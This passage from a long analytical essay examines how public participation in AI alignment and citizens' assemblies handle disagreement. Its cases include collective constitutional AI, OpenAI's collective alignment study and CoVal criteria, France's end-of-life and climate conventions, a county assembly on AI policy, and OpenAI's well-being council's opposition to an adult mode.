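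The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls the experiment a success, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the model's equal or better performance "points the way" to more democratic alignment. The tests do answer the worry that ordinary people's rules might ruin a model, but they can't show whether the model followed those rules, because the researchers had no direct measure of that. The researchers also trained both models on the same prompts, although some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. Anthropic later called this "likely a mistake". A model can also score well on mathematics and bias even if the people who wrote its principles resolved none of their disagreements.

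### Settled, or only left out?

A group settles a conflict when its members accept an answer, even if some dislike it. The 2023 participants never gave one another reasons for their views, and the constitution doesn't answer the questions that divided them. Huang and colleagues list the lack of deliberation among the experiment's limitations. They received no complaints through the form they provided for reporting bad experiences, but participants who disliked the exercise could have closed the page without reporting it.

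Leaving a dispute out can still be sensible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that people can often write constitutions by agreeing on abstract principles and leaving specific disputes for later. In a country, judges and legislators then take up those disputes in public, and voters can replace the legislators. When an AI constitution leaves a dispute out, the company's training methods and the model's other principles determine how the model handles it, and the people who disagreed may never find out what it does.

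A stronger defence is that participants did agree on how to treat disagreement. Under several of the 75 principles, the model should give balanced information that reflects all sides. If a user asks whether the state should put the common good before individual liberty, the model can set out both cases, and each opinion group may find that fair. This doesn't work when the model has to act. If someone asks for a crude joke about a religion, the model either writes it or refuses. The starter statement on free speech would have favoured writing it, and the one on marginalised communities might well have favoured refusing, but the constitution contains neither statement.

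The Collective Intelligence Project later gave similar tools to smaller communities. Its *Community Models* describes work with Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian social media influencers, and people returning to society after long prison sentences. Each community wrote principles, and the software kept those with high support in every opinion group. A model checked its draft answers against the principles before replying. The former prisoners asked for a model that always puts a lawyer's advice before contact with a parole officer, because a therapist working for a parole department can pass on what they say. The deleted statement of 2023 would have barred them from using AI. A national sample might never have proposed their rule, and many of its members might have voted against it.

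All three communities finished their constitutions, but few members used the models much afterwards. The Collective Intelligence Project found that people readily agree to "be fair" but find it much harder to say what that requires. It also concluded that personal chatbots were the wrong place to start, because a user who dislikes an answer can ask for a different one. Pupils can't do that with a tutoring system their school district chose for everyone. Disputes over the rules would matter more there, and a method that leaves out disputed rules would be less useful.

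### OpenAI's study: disputed answers instead of disputed rules

OpenAI's collective alignment study of August 2025 asked people to rank particular answers rather than consider abstract rules. On average, they agreed about 80% of the time with a model applying the company's Model Spec, but this average can hide a united minority. It could mean that everyone disagrees with the model on a fifth of the comparisons, or that a fifth of the people disagree with it on all of them. Group-aware consensus is meant to distinguish these cases, whereas the study left disagreements for later.

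OpenAI used an automated procedure to propose changes to the Spec. A model looked for patterns of disagreement, suggested new wording and kept whatever brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. When a researcher drafted changes by hand, a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The automated method missed that participants wanted the model to pick up an indirect hint of suicide in one conversation. The researcher noticed this, but no researcher could read the responses of a million people.

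Summaries by OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) list what became of three proposals:

- OpenAI adopted a clarification that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician.
- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, which many participants had favoured, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
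- It deferred allowing erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants had supported, until it had better safeguards.

OpenAI's chief executive announced an erotica feature that October, but by March 2026 the company was retreating from it after problems in testing, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). A minority of participants could keep a popular rule out in the 2023 experiment, whereas only the company could do so in OpenAI's study. Participants who found erotica unacceptable had no more power to block it than supporters had to introduce it.

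### CoVal: one set with the conflicts and one without

OpenAI returned to the neglected disagreements in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents the criteria that participants in the 2025 study used to judge answers. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this), and could add and rate their own. Language models then removed unclear or irrelevant entries, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

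The researchers released the criteria in two forms. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including those that contradict one another. CoVal-core keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, which a language model helped select and people reviewed. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives".

In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. In the full set, participants on average wanted the model to state a clear moral objection and to keep a neutral tone that neither scolded nor applauded him. The core set contains neither criterion. Its criteria require the model to warn him about the law and challenge the stereotype, but don't specify whether to tell him he is doing wrong, which is probably the question both sides most wanted answered.

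In another, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core set, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would say that these requirements conflict, and some would reject the second. If such parents had formed an opinion group in the 2023 experiment, they could probably have kept the second requirement out. Gay participants might reply that this veto would leave the model silent about their equality. CoVal-core follows the majority on such questions, while group-aware consensus leaves them unanswered.

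Disagreement can disappear even from CoVal-full when researchers use it to give an answer a single score. They multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If eight people rate a criterion at 10 and eight at −10, the average is zero, so the criterion has no effect on the score, just like one that nobody cares about. But a criterion that one person writes and rates at 10 counts as much as one that sixteen people rate at 5 on average (16^¼ = 2).

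Hitzig and colleagues then asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the participants' combined ranking better, matching it on 75% of pairs with the full set and 76% with the core set. Removing the conflicting criteria therefore barely affected how well the scores predicted the preferences of the group as a whole. The test can't show what people in the minority lost when those criteria were removed, because a combined ranking mostly reflects everyone else. With the full set, researchers can still calculate separate results for different groups, as Hitzig and colleagues recommend.

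### Keeping the disagreement in the constitution

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the losing version of a disputed rule in the constitution itself. The proposal is for a publicly governed AI model in a country such as Denmark. Citizens would propose and challenge rules, and a committee of citizens and developers would mark each rule as settled, contested or underdetermined. An underdetermined rule deliberately leaves the answer to whoever applies it. A contested rule would appear in a main version and one or more minority versions of equal standing. The same committee would write all the versions so that the minority's wording isn't worse.

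To keep people from calling every awkward question contested, anyone proposing the label would have to show that the disagreement survived an informed discussion, is shared by a recognisable section of the public and not just by individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The dropped statements on free speech and marginalised communities might qualify, but only if the disagreement over them survived an informed discussion, which the 2023 participants never had.

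When a model meets a contested rule, Beltoft and colleagues suggest that it could present the range of views, follow the main version unless an operator selects another, or pass the question to a person. They leave the choice to those who train and deploy the model. This lets a hospital and a school use different defaults, but it also lets a developer publish a minority's version and never use it.

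So far, researchers have tested the idea only on simulated people. In each of 100 rounds, 20 of 1,000 citizens proposed a rule, and a committee of 50 voted on it. Half the committee were developers, whom the researchers assumed to be honest, and the rest were citizens chosen by lottery. Honest members correctly judged whether a rule was harmful 85% of the time, while bad actors, who were trying to insert harmful rules, voted for such rules 95% of the time. In nearly every run, at least 90% of the adopted rules were harmless until bad actors made up more than 55% of citizens.

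Most of that resilience comes from the developers' seats. With these voting habits, a harmful rule is expected to win a majority once bad actors hold about 44% of the committee (0.15 + 0.8 × 0.44 ≈ 0.5). If honest developers hold half the seats, bad actors reach that share only when they make up about 88% of citizens, compared with 44% if there are no developers. Runs can fail at lower shares because bad actors propose so many harmful rules that even a few mistaken approvals spoil the text.

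The simulation also gives every rule a fixed label, harmful or harmless, that no honest person would dispute on reflection. In a disagreement about free speech, there is no such label, and each side may think the other's rule harmful. The results are therefore better evidence about sabotage than about sincere objection. Even when every citizen was honest, the committee finished with an average of 465 items waiting, and only 77% of harmless proposals reached the constitution.

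Giving developers three quarters of the seats kept the simulated constitution almost free of harmful rules, no matter how many citizens were bad actors. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the citizens' real power. Even if every citizen on the committee wanted a rule, the developers could vote it down.

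## Dissent after the vote: partial agreement, minority statements and acceptance by the losing side

After a vote settles a body's text, the members who lost still hold their views and may have to sign the result. Signing is easier when members can agree on actions without agreeing on reasons, or when the body publishes the minority's arguments, holds back proposals with weak support, or redrafts in response to critics.

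### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

The collective constitution of 2023 states abstract principles that its writers agreed on and leaves out the cases that divided them. A group can also agree on a particular result while disagreeing about the theory behind it, which Cass Sunstein called an "incompletely theorized agreement" in a 1995 article. One person wants to protect an endangered species because God made it, another because future generations may need it, and both can vote for the same law. Sunstein thinks judges should usually work this way. It saves time, and a court can rule against one side without rejecting that side's whole outlook.

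The best-known example comes from medical ethics. In 1972 the public learned that US government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades to study the disease. Two years later, Congress set up a commission to protect people who take part in research. Its eleven members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, religious ethicists and a civil rights leader.

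Albert Jonsen, one of the eleven commissioners, and Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked for the commission, describe its meetings in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). The commissioners usually agreed on whether a particular kind of experiment, such as one involving children, was acceptable, but they appealed to different principles, some religious and some secular, when they explained their deeper reasons. They made progress by starting with clear cases and comparing harder ones with them.

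The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 names three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. These are broad enough for people of many philosophies to accept. But Jonsen and Toulmin argue that the commissioners were more certain of their judgements about cases than of any principle. Both men were insiders defending casuistry, the method of reasoning from case to case, so their account may make agreement look easier than it was.

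When people agree on a rule for different reasons, their agreement fails when the rule has to cover a case that nobody discussed. Suppose three council members agree that a model should never help anyone prepare for suicide. One believes that life is sacred, another that suicidal people often act on an impulse that would have passed, and the third that a chatbot should not do a doctor's work. Then a dying woman, whose doctors have lawfully approved her request for assisted dying, asks the model to help her write a farewell letter to her children. Under the rule, the model has to refuse. The first member might want that, but the second and third probably would not, because her decision is not impulsive and helping with a letter is not a doctor's work.

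Such splits need not be rare. If each of three reasons independently supports refusal in 90% of new cases, all three lead to the same answer only 73% of the time (0.9^3 + 0.1^3). This is manageable in medical research because a local review board examines each study before it starts, but no board can examine each of a chatbot's conversations in advance. Anthropic explains the reasons for many of its rules to Claude partly so that the model can apply the rules to new situations, but members who never agreed on a reason for a rule have no shared reason to give a model.

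### France: a minority inside the report

France's Citizens' Convention on the End of Life had 184 members, chosen by lottery, who met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), a state advisory assembly, organised it at the government's request. The main dispute was over assisted dying, which here covers both assisted suicide, where patients take the lethal drug themselves, and euthanasia, where someone else gives it to them.

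In the final vote, 76% of members voted to allow assisted dying, 23% voted against and 1% abstained, according to the convention's report, published by CESE. They agreed much more widely about ordinary care, which 97% wanted to improve. On matters such as nurses' pay and care at home, 65 of 105 proposals passed a 66% threshold.

Those 65 proposals are an incompletely theorized agreement. The report presents them as a common foundation whether or not the law on assisted dying changes. Opponents wanted better palliative care, which relieves suffering without trying to cure, because they thought it would make assisted dying unnecessary in almost every case. Supporters wanted both. The two sides could therefore vote to train more doctors, but their agreement didn't settle whether parliament should finish that work before changing the law. Opponents wrote that it should, and called this tackling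 the problem in the right order.

The organisers had accepted early on that the members would not reach unanimity. Claire Thoury, who chaired the convention's governance committee, and Thierry Pech, who had co-chaired the committee for France's earlier climate convention, discuss this choice in *Deux Conventions citoyennes* (2023). They recount that the climate convention had let members file dissenting opinions, as judges do in some international courts. Thoury's committee considered letting opponents of assisted dying write a separate report or attach dissents to the main one, but the members quickly rejected both ideas. They said they were all equal members and wanted one report that reflected the whole debate.

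Some members with minority views still complained that the others weren't listening to them enough, so the committee created eight opinion groups, one opposed to assisted dying and seven in favour of different versions of it. Each group worked out its position in writing. This also meant that the committee didn't have to ask members who rejected assisted dying on principle to help design the procedure for it.

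The report sets out five arguments against assisted dying:

- Doctors and patients don't fully know or use the existing law, which already allows deep sedation until death in some cases.
- Vulnerable people could come under pressure to die.
- The change could drive staff out of a health system that is already short of them.
- It would weaken solidarity and the priority that society gives to protecting life.
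- Any limits would loosen over time, as people excluded by them complained of discrimination.

The opponents' group also explained what had persuaded some of its members, including testimony from medical staff who did not want to cause death. It admitted that some of the other side's arguments had offended its members. A reader learns much more from this than from the 23% figure, and a legislator who supports assisted dying could use the list to write safeguards.

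### Did the French minority accept the result?

Thoury recalls that on the last day a member thanked the 75% for giving the other 25% half of the report and half of the speaking time. The Collège des garants (2023), a panel of four outside experts who monitored the convention, attributes a similar remark to an opponent of assisted dying. The chapter on the arguments for and against assisted dying does give each side about the same number of pages, but in the chapter on opinion groups, the opponents have three pages out of about 26.

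The votes suggest that she was not alone. Members adopted the whole report by 92%, according to CESE's *Fin de vie* (2026), although 23% opposed assisted dying. If the same people took part in both votes, at least 15% of them must have opposed assisted dying but still supported a report whose majority recommended it. A speaker at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, said that 184 of the original 185 members had stayed to the end.

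There is less evidence about how the minority felt. Hoibian, Albérola and Taboury evaluated the convention for CESE. Of the 123 members they surveyed, 57% thought the opinion groups had encouraged debate, while 27% thought the groups had limited the confrontation between views. The published results don't separate opponents of assisted dying from supporters, and unhappy members may have been less willing to answer. The monitors also report that a few participants used manipulative tactics, took their case to sceptical journalists and often said the convention treated them worse than others. The monitors clearly disapproved of these participants, who might describe events differently.

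Giving every view a place also made the report harder to use. It contains 19 models of who should have access to assisted dying and how. Members scored them out of 5, and two tied at 3.33. The monitors feared the result could amount to a refusal to decide. They also found some votes almost impossible to interpret, because opponents could vote on the details of a practice they rejected. When asked which form assisted dying should take, only 18% chose "opposed", although 23% had voted against allowing it. Some of the difference may be opponents choosing the version they disliked least, but the totals can't confirm this.

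Thoury says that the report gives percentages rather than stating that "the convention" wants assisted dying, but one heading describes the convention as in favour. Someone in the 23% minority agreed to sign a record of a disagreement, and could find journalists quoting that heading as her opinion.

The organisers and the monitors drew different lessons about when to vote. Pech argues that early votes harden people into camps, so organisers should delay them as long as possible. The monitors thought voting fairly early had helped, because it showed members which opinion groups existed and prompted those groups to develop their arguments. Both could be right if an early vote only sorts people into working groups and members know they can change their minds. More than half of survey respondents said they had changed their minds at least once.

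Parliament finally adopted a law on assisted dying in July 2026, more than three years after the convention ended.

### Snohomish County: 79% was not enough

In spring 2026, residents of Snohomish County, north of Seattle, spent three weekends deciding how their county government should use AI. Organisers had chosen them by lottery. Some wanted the county to use no AI at all, and others feared the county would fall behind without it.

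KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that the members voted anonymously on their phones and that a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Among other things, they wanted county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, humans to make all final decisions, and a new board of experts, residents and county employees to oversee the county's systems.

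One proposal, that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job, fell short with 79% support. KNKX counted 29 members. If all of them voted, 23 were in favour and six were not, so one more vote would have carried it. Jessica Rhodes, a member who was "very against AI", attributed the difficulty to cost, because she thought the county could not justify paying for a system that did its employees' work while also keeping every employee.

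The proposal still appears in the assembly's final report, on a second list called "broad support", with several dozen recommendations that received between 50% and 80%. County councillors can therefore see that almost four fifths of the members wanted to protect jobs from wholesale replacement. The second list reduces the damage an 80% rule does to popular ideas. It also weakens the veto of the six who objected, because the council could still adopt the proposal they kept off the main list.

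The assembly's sharpest disagreement was about the agenda. Rhodes complained that facilitators dismissed concerns about the environmental effects of data centres and kept steering members back to the set topic. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, which ran the meetings, replied that they had to respect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own list of environmental recommendations outside the sessions, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to print it as an appendix. No voting threshold could have helped Rhodes, because these recommendations never reached a vote.

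Members on both sides said their views had shifted somewhat. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county's use of AI altogether and came to see its value for translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, began to give more weight to social effects. These accounts come from a few people who spoke to a reporter, and the number who took part is uncertain. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 residents began work in May, and New America also gives 40. If 40 started and 29 finished, the assembly lost more than a quarter of its members, and those who remained may have found it easier to agree. The difference may also have a simpler cause, such as a late change in the number of places.

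### The Habermas Machine: redrafting after criticism

In France, a minority wrote its own passages. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead tried revising one joint statement until more people could accept it, using a system they named the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described the system in *Science* in 2024 and tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain. It ran on a language model from 2022, so its prose doesn't show how well current models can write, but the procedure is still of interest.

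Small groups answered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The process had five steps:

1. Each person wrote a short opinion.
2. One model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a program combined the predictions as if counting votes in an election.
4. The group ranked the leading drafts, and its members wrote criticisms of the winner.
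5. The machine used the criticisms to draft new statements, and the group chose again.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and they preferred the revised statements to the first ones. Their opinions were less divided afterwards.

A simulated election gives a minority no special protection. Suppose the machine predicts the ratings, out of 10, that five people would give two drafts. Four of them would give a blunt draft a 9, and the fifth would give it a 1. All five would give a milder draft a 7. The blunt draft wins whether the drafts are compared by average rating (7.4 against 7) or by how many people prefer each one (four against one). An earlier version of the system, from 2022, was tested with several ways of combining ratings, including one that counts only the lowest rating. Under that rule, the milder draft would win.

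In the 2024 version, the fifth person's best opportunity came after the winning statement was chosen, when she could criticise it. Tessler and colleagues compared the wording of the statements with the opinions people had submitted. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave the minority more weight than its numbers alone would have. One likely reason is that people who are happy with a draft have little to say about it, so most of the useful criticism comes from those who are unhappy with it.

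Giving critics extra weight can be fair, since the majority has already shaped the first draft. But like a unanimity rule, it rewards people who exaggerate their objections.

The procedure has other weaknesses. Language models may be less accurate at predicting the wishes of people who write in dialect or a second language, so the simulated election could miscount them without anyone noticing. Participants never spoke to one another, so they saw a smooth summary of the other side's view but did not hear the experiences behind it. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Bakker, object in *AI and Collective Decisions* that research on AI and group decisions has concentrated on efficiency and consensus and neglected how the process itself affects people's willingness to accept a result.

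A statement can also win approval by becoming vague. Everyone might endorse a text saying that young people deserve a voice and that any change to the voting age needs care, but election officials would not know from it whether a 16-year-old may vote. A rule that vague would not help an AI model either.

### What makes losers accept a decision?

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate "losers' consent". Most of the early research was about elections. In *Losers' Consent* (2005), Christopher Anderson and colleagues compared voters across many democracies and found that supporters of losing parties were less satisfied with how democracy worked than supporters of winning parties. The gap was smaller in countries whose institutions gave the losers a share of power.

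Researchers disagree about how much a fair procedure helps the losing side accept a decision. Legal psychologists have long found that people accept an unwelcome ruling more readily if they had a chance to speak and thought the judge treated them with respect. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, reports a series of experiments in which getting the preferred outcome affected acceptance considerably more than the procedure did. A careful process may therefore help losers accept a decision without making them as content with it as the winners.

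Fulay and colleagues tested whether hearing from other participants would help the losing side accept a decision. They recruited 181 American workers online, balanced among liberals, moderates and conservatives, and asked them to vote on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants. The researchers had fixed the results in advance, so every participant was told that the group had decided the other way.

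The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions of 42 to 48 people. About half first gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and opinions. Independently of the interview, about half saw an interactive display before learning the result. It showed other participants as figures on a chart, positioned by how much a model predicted they would support the proposal. Users had to open at least three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, and could listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences. On average, they opened four profiles and listened for six minutes.

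The table gives the display's effects on people who had not been interviewed. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers normally vary.

| | Effect of the display | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understood how the group decided | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trusted the outcome | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Was willing to comply | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Felt that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |

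An effect of 0.71 means that a typical person who saw the display trusted the outcome more than about three quarters of those who didn't. The effect on compliance, which a sponsor might care about most, is smaller and less certain, and would just miss the usual 5% significance threshold. The display also led people to respect others more and see them as more rational, but it did not make them noticeably more curious about the others or keener to talk to them. It had no clear effect on support for the proposals, so losers could evidently think better of the process without changing their minds.

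The interview by itself made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but the display raised trust much less among people who had been interviewed, by only about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had spent 45 minutes explaining themselves were more invested and took defeat harder. If so, a sponsor that asks the public for long, personal contributions and then decides against them may lose trust.

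The experiment can't show which part of the display worked. People without it saw only the proposal and the result, and Fulay and colleagues concede that this was a weak comparison. Several participants said they valued seeing how others had voted, so a plain chart might have produced much of the benefit without recordings. The participants also had little at stake, because no decision would change their wages.

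In follow-up interviews, one participant who had not seen the display called the process "rigged". Another, who had seen it, suspected that the percentages were not real but dropped the suspicion after hearing the recording of their own interview. Both suspicions were right, because the researchers had chosen which profiles to show so that the average would match the result they had fixed. The recordings were real, which made the false count more believable. The losing side therefore needs a way to check a result other than judging how convincing it looks. In France, the four outside monitors certified the convention's votes.

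## The sponsor's answer: what happens when advice is refused

Even when the members of an advisory council agree with one another, the sponsor can reject their advice. Experts who join a council lend the sponsor their reputations and expect some influence in return. The sponsor benefits as soon as it announces the members, but they learn how much influence they have only when they recommend something the sponsor doesn't want to do.

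The sponsor can then adopt the recommendation, refuse it with or without reasons, put off the decision, or say nothing. Suppose a new adviser thinks her company is equally likely to be a good listener, which follows 60% of its council's recommendations, or a poor one, which follows 10%. She also expects a good listener to give a specific reason for 80% of its refusals, and a poor one for 20%. The table shows what she should conclude from the company's first answer.

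| First answer | Chance that the company is a good listener | Chance that it follows the next recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 35% |
| Adoption | 86% | 53% |
| Refusal with a specific reason | 64% | 42% |
| Refusal without one | 10% | 15% |

A well-explained refusal can leave her more confident than she was at the start, but only if companies that listen poorly find it hard to give specific reasons. If every company can write a paragraph about balancing many considerations, she learns nothing from one. Adoption is also weaker evidence than the table suggests if the company had already planned the change.

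If sponsors that listen well delay as often as those that don't, a delay gives a council member no new evidence about her own sponsor. A sponsor that intends to refuse can therefore keep its council together for a while by postponing the decision. Silence has much the same effect until the members decide that no answer is coming.

### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The eight members included researchers on children's use of media, digital treatments for depression, and the effects of social media on mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) assigns them to advise the company and help define healthy interactions with AI, and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". The company had already consulted many of them informally and credits their feedback with shaping the tone of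 the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress, so the members had some reason to expect the company to listen.

Hours after the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff, according to *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the mode. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council it planned to go ahead anyway.

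The council's worry about minors was well founded. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, citing the same investigation, reports that OpenAI's age-detection system was at one point classifying about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that error rate would have let through about 12 million of them, and even a 1% rate would have let through a million, though not all of them would have asked for erotica. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

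In early March the company postponed the launch, saying it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users. On 26 March it put the plan on hold indefinitely. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company did so because it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. Adult mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

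The council got the result it wanted, at least for now, but it was only one of several sources of pressure. Some employees thought the product didn't fit OpenAI's mission. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out. Investors questioned why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. The timing supports this, since OpenAI heard the council's objection in January and carried on for two more months. Still, the research it promised in March was about emotional attachment, one of the council's two concerns, so the company may have taken its reason for stopping from the advisers even if the pressure came from others.

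No news outlet appears to have reported a resignation, but by June 2026 OpenAI's page about the council listed only six members. Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford were missing, though both were among the original eight in Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. They may have left in protest or for an ordinary reason, such as a new job.

The others had good reasons to stay. OpenAI was overriding them on one product while using their help on others. In late February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described working closely with the council on a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact. OpenAI had also promised less than Axon had, which lost nine of its twelve ethics advisers after bypassing a commitment to consult them. OpenAI did consult its council and had never promised to follow its advice.

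Because the eight agreed with one another, the dispute tested how OpenAI would respond to advice, not whether they could tolerate colleagues with different views. Their unanimity also made the refusal more informative. If they had split five to three, a member of the majority could have told herself that the company had sided with the other three.

The bargain was also lopsided because the public knew the names of the well-being council's members from October but learned of their advice only in March, from a newspaper. If OpenAI had launched adult mode in December 2025, as it first planned, a parent might reasonably have assumed that the council approved of it.

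Many participants in OpenAI's 2025 study had given it the opposite advice, supporting erotica for adults. A sponsor that consults two groups can often find one that agrees with it. Unless the sponsor explains why it followed that group, neither group can tell whether its advice made a difference.

### "Without filter" in France

President Emmanuel Macron promised far more to France's Citizens' Convention for Climate. He announced the convention in April 2019, after months of public debates, and said its most fully developed proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, a vote in parliament or direct regulation. *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020), by the French think tank Terra Nova, records these terms. People could dispute which proposals counted as fully developed, but most remembered only the words "without filter".

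The 150 members, chosen by lottery, met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. They were asked to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They produced 149 proposals, which lawyers helped put into legal language. Macron rejected three and promised to forward the other 146. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) lists the three as a tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways, and a change to the preamble of the constitution that would have put the environment above other liberties.

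Ministers then negotiated the remaining proposals with lobbyists and the convention's members, and dropped or weakened many. The convention had wanted to make "ecocide", severe damage to the environment, a crime, but the government's bill made it a lesser offence. Members had proposed banning domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half.

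The bill made some proposals conditional. The convention wanted labels showing the environmental impact of products, but the bill made their introduction depend on an evaluation of trials. In a table comparing the bill with its proposals, the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021) noted that the bill did not specify whether this meant the trials already under way. A minister could truthfully say that the government had accepted the idea of labels, even though it was unclear when they would appear.

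The government also never answered one complaint about the broken promise. Paula Forteza, a member of parliament, put the complaint to the environment minister in May 2021 as a question on behalf of a member of the public (*Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*, Forteza 2021). She renewed the question in January 2022, and it lapsed that June when her term ended.

The members had a chance to judge the government's response at a final online session in February 2021. They graded it from 0 to 10, and Natura Sciences (2021), a French environmental news site, published the averages:

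| What the members graded | Average |
|---|---|
| Whether the government's decisions would bring France closer to its emissions target | 2.5 |
| The offence of ecocide | 2.7 |
| Measures on air travel | 2.8 |
| The government's use of their proposals overall | 3.3 |
| A referendum on adding climate change to the constitution | 6.1 |
| Whether the convention had been useful against climate change | 6.0 |
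| Whether such conventions could improve French democracy | 7.7 |

Only 120 of the 150 took part in the session, but absences can't explain the low grades. If all 120 voted and the other 30 had each given the government 10 for its use of the proposals, the average would have been only 4.6.

The members condemned the sponsor's answer but strongly recommended the method. They had spent well over a year together and did not want to disown their work. Macron now faced a group of well-informed members campaigning against his bill. One member, William Aucant, wrote a "citizens' oath" with six others to recover the spirit of the original agreement, and invited the other members and the public to sign it. He regretted that the members would now promote one plan and the government another.

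The government also abandoned the best-graded item, the constitutional referendum, later in 2021, after the two houses of parliament failed to agree on its wording.

### How much did France adopt?

In February 2021 the government counted 75 measures as implemented and 71 as under way, which accounted for all 146 that Macron had promised. Independent researchers reached very different totals.

| | Adopted unchanged | Adopted in a modified form | Not adopted |
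|---|---|---|---|
| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Some of the gap comes from timing. Courant wrote before parliament passed the climate bill, and looked at that bill and direct government orders, while Averchenkova and colleagues could include later decisions. For example, the bill left out the convention's proposed tax on cars weighing more than 1,400 kilograms, but a separate budget law introduced a tax on cars over 1,800 kilograms.

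How modified proposals are counted matters at least as much. On the 2025 figures, the adoption rate is 71% if a modified proposal counts in full, about 46% if it counts as half, and 20% if it doesn't count. None of these is obviously correct, because "modified" covers both small corrections and changes that defeat a proposal's purpose. For example, the convention wanted all employees to have access to an allowance for cycling or sharing cars to work. Parliament raised the maximum from €400 to €500 a year but left the allowance optional for employers. Réseau Action Climat, a network of environmental groups, objected that it reached fewer than 1% of employees. An official could count this measure as adopted, even though employers who paid nothing before still don't have to pay.

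Averchenkova and colleagues conclude that the convention had more influence than people generally assume, partly because some of its ideas were new to political debate. They also found that the government preferred proposals that offered incentives over those that imposed rules, and responded better to detailed proposals. Detail may have helped because it left officials with less to do, or members may have written in most detail where government experts were already most willing to help.

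Even an undisputed adoption rate would be a poor measure of influence. Suppose an assembly makes 20 recommendations, and the government already plans to carry out 12 of them. If it carries out those 12 and one more, the adoption rate is 65%, but the assembly has changed the government's mind on only one of the other eight, or 12.5%. A sponsor can raise its adoption rate by asking only about things it already wants to do. Organisers would learn more if the sponsor published its plans before the assembly met, so that anyone could see afterwards what had changed.

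The members' anger probably came largely from their expectations. France adopted seven in ten of their proposals in some form, which many advisory bodies would celebrate. But Macron had said "without filter", so the members measured the result against all 146 proposals and noticed each one that was weakened.

### Guaranteeing a vote or a reply

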